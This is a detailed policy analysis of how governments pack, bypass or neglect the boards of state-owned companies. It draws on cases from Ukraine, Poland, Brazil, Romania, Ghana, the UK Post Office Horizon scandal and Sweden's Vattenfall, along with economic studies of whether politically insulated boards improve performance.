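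Donors froze new payments to Ukrenergo but honoured existing commitments, and international aid through the company fell to between 5% and 10% of its earlier level, according to Euromaidan Press. This heavy penalty fell on a grid operator that needed to repair war damage, while Halushchenko stayed in government for another fourteen months. The authorities later arrested Kudrytskyi, who called the case political revenge after his release, according to the Polish research institute OSW.

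### Energoatom's incomplete board

Ukraine's government weakened the board of Energoatom, the state nuclear company, before it had begun work. It delayed the directors' contracts for a year, according to Euromaidan Press. One incoming director, Tim Stone, had planned to review a USD 600 million purchase of Russian-designed reactors from Bulgaria, but he withdrew. When the government finalised the board in January 2025, it left his seat empty, so the board had as many state representatives as independent directors.

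On 10 November 2025 anti-corruption investigators said they had uncovered a scheme in which Energoatom's contractors paid kickbacks of 10% to 15% of their contracts' value. About USD 100 million had passed through the group's laundering office. The next day the cabinet rated the work of Energoatom's supervisory board unsatisfactory, as it had with Naftogaz's board, and dismissed the Energoatom board, according to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers recognized the work of the supervisory board*. ExPro's *The Cabinet of Ministers terminates the powers of Energoatom's Supervisory Board* (2025) lists only four board members at the time.

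NV's *Cabinet dissolves Energoatom's oversight board* (2025) quotes Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko as saying that the board had full authority and the government had not interfered. The board does seem to have been slow. Tymofiy Mylovanov, a member who resigned that day, said it had not supported his proposals to suspend officials under investigation and set up an ethics committee, according to Babel's *The government prematurely dissolved the Supervisory Board of "Energoatom"*. He had an interest in distancing himself from his colleagues, but the governance specialist Andrii Boytsun also thinks the members did little to confront the problems.

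Boytsun nevertheless says the main failure was the shareholder's. He says in the Kyiv Independent's *Despite wartime reforms, Ukraine's state-owned company clean-up still misses the mark* that Halushchenko's allies had taken over the company's internal safeguards, including the security director's office. The delayed contracts and the empty seat are also hard to reconcile with Svyrydenko's claim that the government had not interfered.

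The government then began replacing boards at 12 companies, some of which had competent directors. In December 2025 the acting energy minister dismissed all five supervisory board members at Ukrainian Distribution Networks, three of them independent, according to *All members of Ukrainian Distribution Networks Supervisory Board dismissed* (2025), a report by the Moscow agency Interfax that cites Ukrainian media. A government uses the same power to remove corrupt or passive directors as it does to remove troublesome ones, and outsiders can often tell which it is doing only when they see how it chooses the successors.

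The process for choosing successors at Energoatom was much better than before. The government newspaper Uriadovyi Kurier reports that observers from the EU, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), the IFC and Ukraine's business ombudsman took part in the nomination committee, which voted unanimously on the four independent directors. UNN's *Government appoints new supervisory board for Energoatom* reports that the government followed its partners' advice to hold a full competition instead of a shortened one. However, the three state representatives included a deputy economy minister, which fits poorly with the OECD's advice to keep senior members of the executive off boards.

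Two of the new independent directors resigned in the spring of 2026, saying they lacked the time. Their departure could have left another long vacancy, but the government had used only four names from the competition's shortlist of 15. The economy minister said replacements would come from the applicants, and by July the government had filled both seats, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt completes formation of supervisory boards of Energoatom and GTSOU*. On 20 September the board chose Yuriy Tkachuk as chief executive through a competition, as DSnews (2026) reports.

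Ukraine's arms procurement agency is a more extreme case. On the eve of the board's first meeting in December 2024, the defence ministry rewrote the agency's charter to give itself power over the director's job. The board still renewed the contract of the director, Maryna Bezrukova. After a foreign member resigned, the government dismissed its own two representatives, which left the board without a quorum, according to Euromaidan Press. This disabled the board without the dismissal of any independent director. The ministry then removed Bezrukova.

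### Turnover within the law in Poland

Polish governments have had less need for such manoeuvres because company law lets the shareholders' meeting replace the supervisory board, which can then replace the management. After the Law and Justice party won the election of October 2015, the new government changed the leadership of most large state companies within months. Wojciech Jasiński, a Law and Justice member of parliament and former treasury minister, became chief executive of the oil company Orlen. Daniel Obajtek, a former Law and Justice mayor, took over the job in 2018.

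Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 and made similarly broad leadership changes at state-owned companies. Obajtek left Orlen on 5 February 2024, and a shareholders' meeting replaced the supervisory board the next day. The new government could reasonably argue that it was removing party appointees, and that leaving them in place would have rewarded the party that appointed them. But its opponents can make the same argument after the next change of government, and directors will expect to lose their seats however well they perform.

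The OECD's 2022–23 benchmarking, done between the two waves of dismissals, put Poland in the top category for board nominations. That grade could accurately reflect how candidates were vetted and still show little about political turnover, because an election can decide which well-qualified candidate gets the seat. Poland was only in Category 3 for independent directors, who might have provided some continuity.

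The vetting also had a weakness. Polish law lets candidates for these boards qualify with a Master of Business Administration (MBA) degree, among other credentials. A formal qualification is easy for a ministry to check, which gives candidates a reason to buy one. Prosecutors have since accused Collegium Humanum, a private university in Warsaw, of selling MBAs, including to politicians and officials.

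Private shareholders offered little protection. The state held 49.9% of Orlen, which is normally enough to win at a shareholder meeting because not every other shareholder votes. The company also didn't depend on international donors who could object.

### Brazil's ban on party officials

Brazil tried to stop political appointments to state companies by statute. From 2014, investigators uncovered a scheme in which contractors overcharged the state oil company Petrobras and bribed its executives and the politicians who backed them. Congress responded with Law 13,303 of 2016. It barred ministers, legislators and party leaders from the boards and management of state companies, along with anyone who had helped run a party or an election campaign in the previous 36 months. It also required at least a quarter of directors to be independent in most cases and guaranteed minority shareholders a board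 seat.

The ban didn't stop a president from removing people who met its conditions. Petrobras had four chief executives between January 2021 and June 2022, as President Jair Bolsonaro objected to rising fuel prices. He could put pressure on the company without installing a party official, because each new chief executive could see that the last one had left over fuel prices.

After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the presidency in October 2022, his allies tried to change the eligibility rule. In December the lower house voted to cut the 36-month wait to 30 days, but the bill stalled in the Senate. A party in Lula's coalition had also challenged the ban in the Supreme Court, and in March 2023 Justice Ricardo Lewandowski suspended its main restrictions while the case continued.

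The full court upheld the ban in May 2024 but let everyone appointed during the suspension keep their posts. This spared the companies another round of dismissals, but the government had had nearly 14 months to appoint people the law would otherwise have excluded, and they could now stay. A future government could try the same approach even if it expected to lose in court eventually.

Brazil's ban is stricter than the OECD's advice on former politicians, yet the OECD put the country in Category 3 for nominations. So the benchmarking grades for Poland and Brazil are a poor guide to how easily a new president or prime minister could put allies in charge.

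### Interim managers in Romania

Romanian law requires state companies to choose their directors and executives through a competitive selection, but it allows interim appointments while a selection is under way. Companies need this exception because a director may die or resign without warning, but ministries have repeatedly used it to avoid the selection altogether by making one interim appointment after another.

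Appointing managers on repeated interim mandates gives a minister more influence than a political appointment to a full term would. A manager on six-month mandates would face eight decisions about reappointment in four years, compared with one for a manager on a four-year term. An interim manager who refuses a minister's request may lose the job within weeks, and the minister doesn't have to give a reason.

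Romania promised the EU that it would reduce the number of companies under provisional management, as part of the plan that governs its payments from the bloc's recovery fund, but the problem persisted into 2026. In February a committee under Deputy Prime Minister Oana Gheorghiu reviewed the interim mandates and told ministries responsible for energy and transport companies to report their progress or explain what was blocking it (Prompt Media, 2026). They had until the end of that week to report to AMEPIP, the agency that monitors state companies.

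The EU's money seems to have led deputy prime ministers to spend time on the matter. But the fund makes its last payments in 2026, and a ministry that can stall until then faces less pressure afterwards. A legal limit on the total time a post can be filled by interim appointees, regardless of how many people hold it in turn, would still apply after the fund ends.

### Presidential appointments in Ghana

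Ghana's new procedure for appointing directors and chief executives barely operates, so the government has hardly had to evade it. The country's ownership policy requires its State Interests and Governance Authority to design a process for vetting and shortlisting candidates. An IMF report, described by MyJoyOnline in September 2026, found that this framework was still at an early stage and that, in practice, appointments "remain highly political and centralised in the Presidency".

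In Ghana, the president typically chooses chief executives, often after consulting the minister, and boards have little say. The chairs of major companies are frequently ministers, members of parliament or party officials. At the Ghana Ports and Harbours Authority, the national chairman of the governing party chaired the board, and the IMF noted that this arrangement continued after the change of government in 2025. Both parties that alternate in power benefit from the system, so the opposition has less reason to demand an end to it than its complaints might suggest.

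The IMF connects these appointments with weak oversight and financial risk. Ghana's SOEs had liabilities of about GH¢282 billion in 2024, roughly a quarter of GDP, and the ten largest companies held about 85% of them. This doesn't prove that political boards caused the debts, since energy companies can also lose money because the state keeps tariffs low or customers don't pay. But a chair from the governing party is poorly placed to object to low tariffs or unpaid bills.

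The IMF recommends gradually reducing the number of active politicians on boards and training their replacements, since some technical sectors lack experienced candidates. Ghana News Agency's *IMF calls for major overhaul of State-Owned Enterprises* (2026) reports that the IMF repeated the call for merit-based appointments in its annual review of the economy. In its 2026 programme documents, the IMF also accepts that Ghana could run a smaller budget surplus from 2027 if it makes progress on several reforms, including SOE oversight. This gives the finance ministry a reason to act, but "oversight" could mean better accounts and debt monitoring while the president still chooses the boards.

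### What slowed them down

Lenders had the most visible effect, but only under certain conditions. At Naftogaz they protested after the fact, and at Ukrenergo their warning beforehand failed. They achieved more at Energoatom, where the scandal had weakened the government and they could ask for specific things, such as a full competition with their own observers. A minister can sidestep a general appeal for good governance without refusing anything specific. Cutting off money is also a crude threat when a country at war depends on the company for electricity, as donors found at Ukrenergo.

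Resignations inform the public and deprive the government of directors with good reputations, and they have the most effect when a lender is paying attention. But a director who resigns can no longer vote. Dobbeni and Andreasen might have done more to restrain the new management by staying, though their reputations would also have made it look more credible. Some directors have a financial incentive to stay. Boytsun says that Ukrainian authorities ask certain boards to do as little as possible in return for fees of up to EUR 20,000 a month.

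Courts can overrule a government, which neither lenders nor directors can do, but Brazil's courts took too long to undo the appointments. Courts would be more useful if they could freeze a disputed appointment while they considered it. Minority shareholders did little in these cases. The three Ukrainian energy companies had none, and at Orlen the state could usually outvote them. The board seat Brazil guarantees them gives them information and a voice, but not enough votes to prevent a chief executive's dismissal.

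National penalties for undue influence often target the wrong person. In the OECD's 2024 survey, 23 of 42 jurisdictions, including Poland and Romania, said that a director who gave in to outside influence would face dismissal. But in a state-owned company the owner usually decides on dismissal, and the owner may be the source of the pressure. In that case, a director who gives in to a minister has little reason to fear dismissal until a rival party takes office.

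Some of the loopholes have fairly simple fixes. Directors could stay until their successors arrive, so a minister would gain nothing from a vacancy, and a reserve list like Energoatom's would shorten the wait. Arvid Tuerkner of the EBRD has suggested a model charter for Ukrainian SOEs with standard provisions that leave less room for state influence. The charter would have to bind the shareholder as well as the board, since a ministry that can rewrite it the night before a meeting can remove any protection in it. If the main protections were in a statute, the government would at least have to ask parliament to change them, as Lula's allies had to when they tried to shorten Brazil's cooling-off period.

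## What goes wrong when the state keeps too much distance?

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 700 people who ran post office branches, because the Horizon accounting system showed losses that weren't real. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* puts the number wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. By 30 September 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

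The state owned the Post Office throughout, and Fujitsu supplied Horizon. Most of those convicted were sub-postmasters, self-employed people who ran branches under contract and had to cover any shortfall themselves. Anyone in England and Wales can bring a private prosecution, and the Post Office used that right, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in the same case. Unlike the governments of Ukraine and Poland, which wanted too much control over their companies, British ministers and officials believed for years what the Post Office told them.

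### What the inquiry has published

The statutory inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has published one of six planned volumes. That volume, released in July 2025, covers the human impact and redress. It also finds that senior people at the Post Office should have known that Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as Payne reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (2025).

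The other volumes will cover Horizon from its beginnings. In July 2026 the *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) reported that they were still some months away. Williams was also still sending warning letters to people he intends to criticise, and their replies may change his mind. The inquiry therefore has no published findings yet on what the board, the owner's representatives and ministers knew about Horizon before 2019.

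Until then, the main account of the owner's role comes from its representative, UK Government Investments (UKGI), a Treasury-owned company that acts as shareholder on behalf of government departments. UKGI took over in 2016 from the Shareholder Executive, a unit inside government. In *Closing Submissions on Behalf of UK Government Investments* (2024), UKGI admits that both bodies were at times too trusting and too ready to dismiss sub-postmasters' concerns. It also claims that Post Office executives kept vital information from it, and that none of its staff hid a defect or a wrongful conviction.

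UKGI's admissions deserve more weight than its defence, because it had reasons not to make them. But the admissions also serve UKGI's interests, since it wants to keep its role and tells the inquiry that the present structure is fundamentally sound.

### What reached the board and the minister

Until April 2012 the Post Office was a subsidiary of Royal Mail, and the Shareholder Executive had no seat on either board. When it briefed ministers about Horizon, the Shareholder Executive largely repeated what the companies told it. When the Post Office became a separate company, the business secretary, Vince Cable, put an official, Susannah Storey, on its board despite the company's reluctance. Most of the prosecutions were over by then, so the main question was whether the convictions were sound.

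In May 2012 the chair and chief executive told the new board that two MPs had raised concerns about Horizon. The company had hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate. Managers presented the review as a way to reassure doubters about a system that the managers themselves fully trusted. By UKGI's account, much of the worrying information did not reach the owner over the next four years.

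| Date | What someone had found | What reached the owner's side |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | Second Sight's interim report identified two errors and criticised the company | A week earlier, managers told the board that the errors were a "red herring" |
| 2013 | A lawyer, Simon Clarke, advised that the company had relied on tainted expert evidence in prosecutions | Neither the board nor the shareholder team received the advice |
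| April to June 2014 | The accountancy firm Deloitte raised the possibility of remote access to Horizon | The board received this by email but did not order a fuller investigation |
| February 2016 | Jonathan Swift KC, a senior barrister, reported significant concerns | The minister received a reassuring letter from the company's chair instead of the report |

The Deloitte material weakens the claim that executives hid everything, because the directors knew in 2014 that someone outside a branch could change its records. That meant a shortfall at a branch might not have been caused by the sub-postmaster. UKGI accepts that the directors seem to have missed a significant opportunity.

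In response to Second Sight's report, the board demanded action and set up a sub-committee, and the company started a mediation scheme and a review of past prosecutions. The inquiry's corporate governance experts thought the directors at first worried more about how the company had handled the investigation than about what the accountants had found. UKGI replies that this was true only in the immediate aftermath. The experts' view is evidence to the inquiry, and Williams may or may not adopt it.

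Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the minister who took over responsibility for the Post Office in May 2015, was quickly concerned and asked the company's new chair, Tim Parker, to carry out a fresh review. Parker instructed Swift, and in March 2016 he wrote to her that the company had met its duties as a prosecutor and that there was no evidence that a technical fault had left a sub-postmaster liable for a loss. According to UKGI, the board and the shareholder team did not see Swift's report either. Because the minister had asked the company's chair to run the review, its results went to him first.

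Sub-postmasters began a group lawsuit in April 2016, and for two years the owner's side mostly waited for the outcome. Tom Cooper, who became the shareholder's director in 2018, was more sceptical. The company did not agree to share its legal advice with him until June that year, and he came to doubt some of its arguments about the sub-postmasters' contracts. He also arranged for executives to meet the minister, hoping they would plan for defeat, but they did little. In November he asked whether the civil case affected past convictions. UKGI believes nobody had linked the two before, although the concerns had reached the board six years earlier.

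The High Court ruled against the Post Office on the contracts in March 2019 and on Horizon's reliability that December. Cooper's experience suggests that a curious director isn't enough if he arrives late, holds only one board seat and faces managers who have already committed to a legal strategy.

### Why the owner believed the company

Each level above the engineers depended on the one below for its information. The lawyer for Paula Vennells, the former chief executive, told the inquiry that her senior team had kept key facts from her, according to the BBC's *Paula Vennells laughed at on final day of Post Office inquiry*. UKGI blames the executives. The department's lawyer admitted that the government had failed to prevent the harm but also pointed to the assurances that civil servants had given ministers, as the BBC's *The Post Office inquiry concludes, with applause in the room* reports.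 Each of these claims may be partly true, and each moves some of the blame down a level.

Governments find technical claims especially hard to check from above, and would have the same difficulty with an AI developer's claims about safety. In 2014 the company argued that 78,000 people used Horizon in 11,500 branches, that it handled 6 million transactions a day, and that two years of investigation had found no systemic problem. But if just one transaction in a million went wrong, Horizon would still have made six errors a day, or about 2,200 a year, and any one of them could have left a sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall. An official doesn't need to understand software to ask how the company distinguished theft from such errors.

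The sub-postmasters, who could have answered, were outside the reporting chain. They had been describing the errors for years, and their campaign group had found MPs who believed them. But the shareholder team heard their complaints alongside the company's detailed rebuttals, and the company had more staff, more documents and regular meetings with officials.

There was also nearly always a review under way. Second Sight's work led to the mediation scheme, which overlapped with Deloitte's work. Then came Parker's review, another by the body that examines possible miscarriages of justice, and the lawsuit. UKGI asks the inquiry to consider this when judging why UKGI didn't do more. That argument is reasonable for any one month, since officials shouldn't normally pre-empt an investigation, but over seven years the reviews meant that officials nearly always had a reason to wait.

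Finally, the arm's-length principle gave the government an acceptable reason not to look into complaints. In May 2010 Ed Davey, then the minister for postal services, declined to meet Alan Bates, who led the sub-postmasters' campaign. Davey wrote that the government kept its distance to give the company commercial freedom, and that Horizon was an operational and contractual matter for the company. He met Bates that October. UKGI makes a similar argument about the later period, saying that individual cases weren't the responsibility of non-executive directors or the shareholder. The department's closing submissions, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) published, also have sections on the arm's-length model and on the divide between strategic and operational matters.

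This divide is a problem because the wrongful convictions were individual cases. A disputed shortfall in one village is an operational matter, but several hundred similar disputes are evidence about the whole company. An owner who declines to look at each case will never notice that they are similar.

### Vattenfall's purchase of Nuon

Distance can also leave it unclear who approved a large investment. In February 2009 Vattenfall, an energy company wholly owned by the Swedish state, agreed to buy the generation and supply business of the Dutch company Nuon for EUR 8.5 billion. It paid for 49% that July and committed to buying the rest over six years.

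Vattenfall told the enterprise ministry about the purchase beforehand and presented it as a way to become a leading European energy company. The board approved the purchase without a formal cabinet decision, and ministers later maintained that it had been the board's responsibility. Parliament's Constitution Committee then had to examine how far the government had been involved.

Nuon relied heavily on gas and coal. Demand for electricity weakened after the financial crisis, subsidised wind and solar power expanded, and wholesale prices fell. In July 2013 Vattenfall wrote down its assets by SEK 29.7 billion, or about EUR 3.4 billion, and the Dutch business accounted for a large share of the write-down.

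A more active owner might well have made the same mistake. The German utility RWE, a listed company, agreed to buy Nuon's rival Essent for about EUR 9 billion a month before Vattenfall's deal, and it later wrote down its Dutch power stations too. The stronger criticism of the Swedish government concerns accountability. No minister had to approve or reject the investment, even though the state carried the risk and the deal changed what kind of company it owned.

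In 2010 parliament gave Vattenfall a new mandate, to earn a market return by running a commercial energy business that would be among the leaders in environmentally sustainable production. The mandate responded partly to the Nuon purchase and partly to a political row over Vattenfall's liability for its German nuclear plants. In 2012 the state set new financial targets, including a range for debt relative to equity. A debt target makes another purchase as large as Nuon harder without requiring a minister to judge each deal.

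Sweden could also have put the purchase of Nuon to a shareholders' meeting. The OECD counts approving extraordinary transactions among an owner's basic rights, so a recorded vote would have been compatible with the board's independence under the Guidelines. Ministers would have had to take advice on the price and then answer for their vote.

### Would the Guidelines have helped?

Several of the Guidelines address what went wrong at the Post Office. As an informed and active owner, the state should set up systems to monitor performance (II.F.4). A company should have a system for identifying and reporting risks (V.B), and its board should actively oversee that system (VI.J). Its internal auditors should report directly to the board and the audit committee (V.C).

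V.C looks the most useful, since bad news repeatedly reached the executives but not the board. Auditors who answered to the board could have examined how the company investigated shortfalls and told the directors what they found without asking the chief executive's permission. But they would first have needed to list prosecutions as a risk. The Post Office did have an audit and risk committee, and the shareholder's director sat on it. Clarke's warning was also legal advice rather than an audit finding, so V.C wouldn't necessarily have brought it to the board.

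Other provisions made it easier to justify passivity. Under II.B the state should refrain from intervening in management, and a minister could easily count a disputed branch account as management. The annotation to II.C is more of a problem, because it recommends strict limits on who sees information from the boardroom and gives the state no more access than its shareholding provides. The Post Office's early restrictions on Storey, who couldn't freely share board papers with the Shareholder Executive, were close to what the annotation recommends. II.C also makes the chair the usual channel to the owner, and the chair's letter misled Neville-Rolfe.

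A defender of the Guidelines can reply that they condemn passive ownership as clearly as they condemn interference. The OECD also suggests that owners bring in outside specialists for evaluation and monitoring. On this view, Britain failed because it followed only half of the Guidelines. A sole shareholder can also write wider information rights into a company's articles, so the limit in II.C needn't have kept the state from getting the information it needed.

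The reply is largely right, but in practice a cautious official will take more care to avoid interfering than to avoid being too passive, because interference is easier to see. A minister and her critics know when she has given an order, but nobody can say at what point an owner has become too passive. The Guidelines would be more balanced if they distinguished asking for information from giving instructions. The state could have demanded Swift's full report and still left every management decision with the company.

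More power over the Post Office would have helped less than accurate information. Since 2020 the minister has been able to give its board a formal direction, but UKGI told the inquiry that ministers already had the powers they needed if they were willing to use them. Neville-Rolfe did use her influence, but she didn't get an accurate answer. She might have got one by appointing the reviewer herself and having the report sent to her.

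An owner can't investigate everything in this way. According to the *UK Government Investments Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25*, UKGI acts for nine departments across 26 bodies and companies, and it told the inquiry that it had around 150 staff. UKGI therefore needs a rule for when to stop relying on a company. It suggests leaning towards intervention when there is serious public concern, but concern about Horizon became widespread only after people had gone to prison. A better trigger would be the harm a company can do to individuals if it is wrong. Few state-owned companies prosecute people on the evidence of their own computers, so the owner would have had enough staff to check the Post Office's evidence.

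## Do politically insulated boards improve company performance?

Cases such as Ukrenergo and the Post Office can't show whether companies usually do better when ministers can't pack, instruct or dismiss their boards, because journalists and inquiries mostly study companies that failed. Economists have studied this using models of why politicians interfere and data on thousands of companies.

### Buying support with jobs

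*Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) starts from the observation that many state companies employ more people than they need, and that ministers know it. It cites research on US municipal services, where public agencies typically used 20% to 30% more staff than private contractors for the same output. The paper argues that politicians tolerate the waste because the extra jobs win them support from unions and employees.

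In their model, a politician and a manager bargain over the number of surplus workers, L, and the net subsidy from the Treasury, T. The workers bring the politician support worth B(L), but the subsidy has a political cost of C(T) because the finance ministry and taxpayers object to it. The company pays each worker a wage of w. A politician who controls hiring adds workers until the support from one more equals the political cost of the subsidy that pays for that worker, or B′(L) = wC′(T). If the manager controls hiring, the politician has to offer a subsidy larger than the surplus workers' wages to get them hired.

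Insulating a board is like moving control over hiring to the manager while the state keeps its shares. Suppose private investors own 30% of NatPower, the imaginary electricity company, and it would break even without surplus staff. The minister values each euro of surplus wages at 50 cents of political support, and a net subsidy of EUR T million has a political cost of T²/400 million. That cost is twice as high in the last two rows of the table.

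| Who controls hiring | Political cost of subsidies | Surplus wages (EUR million) | Net cost to the Treasury (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Normal | 100 | 100 |
| Insulated board | Normal | 75 | 100 |
| Minister | Doubled | 50 | 50 |
| Insulated board | Doubled | 37.5 | 50 |

The insulated board cuts surplus wages by a quarter but saves the Treasury nothing, because the private shareholders collect EUR 25 million for agreeing to keep the remaining surplus jobs. Making subsidies harder to grant halves both surplus wages and Treasury spending, whoever controls hiring. These proportions depend on the invented numbers, but the model predicts less waste when managers control hiring, as long as nobody pays bribes.

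If the minister and the manager can pay each other, who controls hiring doesn't affect the number of jobs. They agree on the number that maximizes their combined gain and split that gain in cash. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that corruption ever works this smoothly, since no court will enforce a bribe, but the result suggests that politically insulated boards will help least where corruption is worst.

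In the model, selling shares without giving up control also makes overstaffing worse. If NatPower earned EUR 40 million before paying surplus staff, the private investors' share would be EUR 12 million. A minister who controlled hiring could spend that on jobs too, raising surplus wages to EUR 112 million.

However, Shleifer and Vishny assume that managers serve the shareholders. Their model therefore leaves out the main danger of having a distant owner, which is that managers will serve themselves. It can explain why ministers overstaff companies, but because of this omission it can't show that insulation is better on balance.

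### Companies that expect a rescue

The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" for the situation of a company that expects the state to cover its losses. Its managers have less reason to control costs or turn down bad investments, because the company won't close if they fail.

An insulated board doesn't remove the expectation of a rescue. It may even make the problem worse, because independent directors who count on a rescue can approve a risky investment that no minister has examined. Under Kornai's theory, performance should improve when rescues become less likely, and changing the directors should do little by itself. Shleifer and Vishny's theory predicts that removing politicians from control will reduce surplus jobs even if subsidies remain available.

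### What the OECD's comparison can't separate

The OECD's October 2026 report has the broadest recent comparison. According to ABC Color, state companies in construction, industry, mining, property, services and wholesale trade had an average return on equity of 4.7% between 2013 and 2024, against 6.7% for other companies. The gap was about three percentage points in services and construction, but state companies did better than private ones in mining.

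This comparison sorts companies by who owns them, so it can't show what their boards contributed. It counts both a Norwegian company with an independent board and a Chinese company with a chief executive chosen by the Communist Party as state companies. More than half of the non-financial companies in the dataset are Chinese. The share of Chinese state companies making a loss rose from 17% in 2013 to 27% in 2024, and their median return on equity fell from 6% to 4%. Results improved in Latin America and Africa, which the OECD attributes mainly to state companies there being concentrated in mining.

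State support and public duties also distort the returns, in opposite directions. The OECD's earlier study of industrial subsidies shows that state enterprises pay lower risk premiums on their debt and benefit more from cheap energy, which raises their profits. The OECD still found that state enterprises in manufacturing tended to underperform financially. But a company that has to serve remote villages or hold down prices without full compensation will report a lower profit, however well its managers run it.

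These duties could explain the whole gap at some companies. If NatPower had equity of EUR 10 billion, two percentage points of return would be EUR 200 million a year, the same as the cost of the pre-election price freeze described earlier. Analysts could correct for this if companies accounted for public services separately, but only 17% of the Asia-Pacific countries in the OECD's survey both reimburse the actual costs of such services and require separate accounts for them, according to Thời báo Tài chính Việt Nam.

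### Political directors in Italy

Studies of individual boards address the question more directly. In *Board composition, political connections, and performance in state-owned enterprises*, Menozzi, Gutiérrez Urtiaga and Vannoni (2012) collected data on 1,630 directors of 114 Italian local utilities between 1994 and 2004. They found that politically connected directors dominated the boards and had a positive, statistically significant effect on employment and a negative effect on performance.

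Shleifer and Vishny's model predicts this pattern. But towns choose their utilities' directors, and a town with high unemployment might both appoint politicians and want its utility to hire more people. New laws during the period also forced many of the utilities to change their legal form and let private investors in, which may have changed boards and staffing at the same time.

A later Italian study, *Board composition and performance of state-owned enterprises* (Baltrunaite, Cannella and colleagues, 2021), avoids part of this problem by using two legal reforms that took effect from 2012. One required boards to reserve 20% of seats, and later 33%, for the less represented sex. The other barred people from executive posts if they had recently held local political office nearby. Both applied to companies in which public bodies held a majority stake, but not to those in which they held a minority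 stake.

The study covers 3,473 majority-owned and 3,124 minority-owned companies from 2008 to 2018. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how much more the majority-owned companies changed than the minority-owned ones. The changes in the minority-owned companies serve as an estimate of what would have happened without the reforms. This is reasonable because the shares of women and politicians had moved in parallel in the two groups before 2012.

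| Outcome | Average in 2011, both groups | Estimated effect of the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Women on the board | 10% | +3.9 percentage points |
| Former politicians on the board | 26% | −2.1 percentage points |
| Directors over 65 | 15% | −1.8 percentage points |
| Gross profit as a share of assets | −4% | +1.1 percentage points |
| Leverage | 70% | −0.9 percentage points |
| Revenue per worker | – | No significant change |

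The gain in profitability is small but fairly well established. The evidence for a fall in leverage is weaker, since the result is significant only at the 10% level once the estimate allows for regional and industry trends. The profitability figures must be the ratio of profit to assets described in the study's main text. A note in the study calls profitability a yes-or-no variable, but the reported average is negative, which a yes-or-no variable can't have.

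The study can't separate the effect of removing politicians from the effect of the quota, and the quota probably did more. If having fewer politicians explained the whole gain in profit, each percentage-point drop in their share of board seats would have added about half a point of profit. Politicians held 32% of the seats at majority-owned companies, so removing all of them would add about 16 points, which is implausibly large for companies that on average made a loss.

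The reforms may have worked mainly by bringing in more capable directors. Baltrunaite and colleagues estimated each director's talent from how much they added to firms' productivity, and found that average talent on the affected boards rose by almost 5%. About 40% of the increase came from more talented men joining, a similar share from women joining, and about a fifth from less talented men leaving. Even the politicians who joined were more talented than before. On this evidence, choosing directors on merit may matter as much as keeping them independent of politics. But revenue per worker didn't improve, which is odd if the new directors were better at raising productivity.

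Revenue per worker is also a test of the theory about surplus jobs, because it should have risen if the new boards had cut overstaffing. It stayed flat, perhaps because the reforms removed so few politicians, or because they changed who sat on the board without changing what the local council wanted from the company.

The study also looked at services such as buses, waste collection and water, for which profit is a poor measure. It compared regions and services by the market share of majority-owned companies. Moving from the lower quarter of that range to the upper quarter was associated with an increase in quality of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The result holds for both citizens' satisfaction and objective measures such as water leakage, though the estimate for the objective measures is barely larger than its margin of error.

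Rules about who may sit on a board can give owners a reason to abolish it, and some public owners avoided the quota this way. The quota didn't directly apply to sole directors, and the share of majority-owned companies with a sole director rose from 23% in 2011 to 38% in 2018. At minority-owned companies, the share rose only from 18% to 22%.

### Singapore's premium

Singapore is the usual example of state ownership without political meddling. *Government Ownership and the Performance of Government-Linked Companies* (Ang and Ding, 2006) compared Singapore's government-linked companies, whose main shareholder is the state investor Temasek, with other local companies. The government-linked companies had higher market valuations and better corporate governance, even after adjustment for profitability, debt, size and foreign ownership.

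Either cheap credit or good boards could explain such a premium. Li and Lee studied Singapore's listed property trusts and found that government-linked trusts had a Tobin's Q (a company's market value relative to the value of its assets) 13.3% higher than that of other trusts. The government-linked trusts were more likely to have an independent chair, but they also paid about half a percentage point less interest, and Li and Lee conclude that the cheaper finance explains the higher value. If lenders charge less because they expect the state to stand behind the trusts, the premium reflects Kornai's soft budget constraint. But lenders might also charge less because they trust independent chairs, in which case governance explains part of the premium.

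Property trusts are an unusual business that depends heavily on borrowing, so the finding may not apply to an airline or a shipyard. But Ang and Ding adjusted for how much a company borrows, which doesn't rule out an advantage in how cheaply it borrows.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Countries that insulate their boards tend to have other strengths. Finland and Norway have independent courts, a free press and competent civil services, any of which might make a state company perform better. If we compared them with Ghana, we would credit their boards with the effects of these institutions too. Studying Italy's reforms avoids this problem because both groups of companies operated in the same country.

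Governments also choose which companies to release from control. A minister may give up a state hotel chain but keep control of the electricity company, because voters notice electricity prices. The hotel chain may then earn more only because it is in an easier business. Insulated boards can also look less effective than they are if a government brings in independent directors only after a scandal, as Ukraine did at Energoatom.

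In Shleifer and Vishny's basic model, politicians never want to give up control of a company. The exceptions are governments that answer to taxpayers, which would probably cut subsidies as well. A researcher would then struggle to tell whether the new board or the subsidy cuts had raised profits.

Brazil may offer a cleaner test. Its 2016 law changed several rules at once, so a comparison of companies before and after 2016 would mix their effects. But the court suspension that began in March 2023 affected only the ban on party officials. Researchers could compare companies that appointed people the ban had excluded during the suspension with companies that didn't. That comparison could still mislead, because a new president had taken office less than three months before the suspension, and his government may have made such appointments where it already planned to change a company's policy.

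Higher profit isn't always an improvement. Shleifer and Vishny point out that politicians make some state companies charge too little and others, such as Finland's state liquor company Alko, charge monopoly prices. A board that raised a monopoly's prices would increase the company's return on equity at its customers' expense.

### Jobs and profits, but not safety

The evidence suggests that political directors tend to increase employment and reduce profits, and that better-chosen boards can raise profits slightly. The employment finding rests mainly on data from Italian utilities before 2005. The best evidence on profits comes from a reform that changed the number of women on boards more than the number of politicians.

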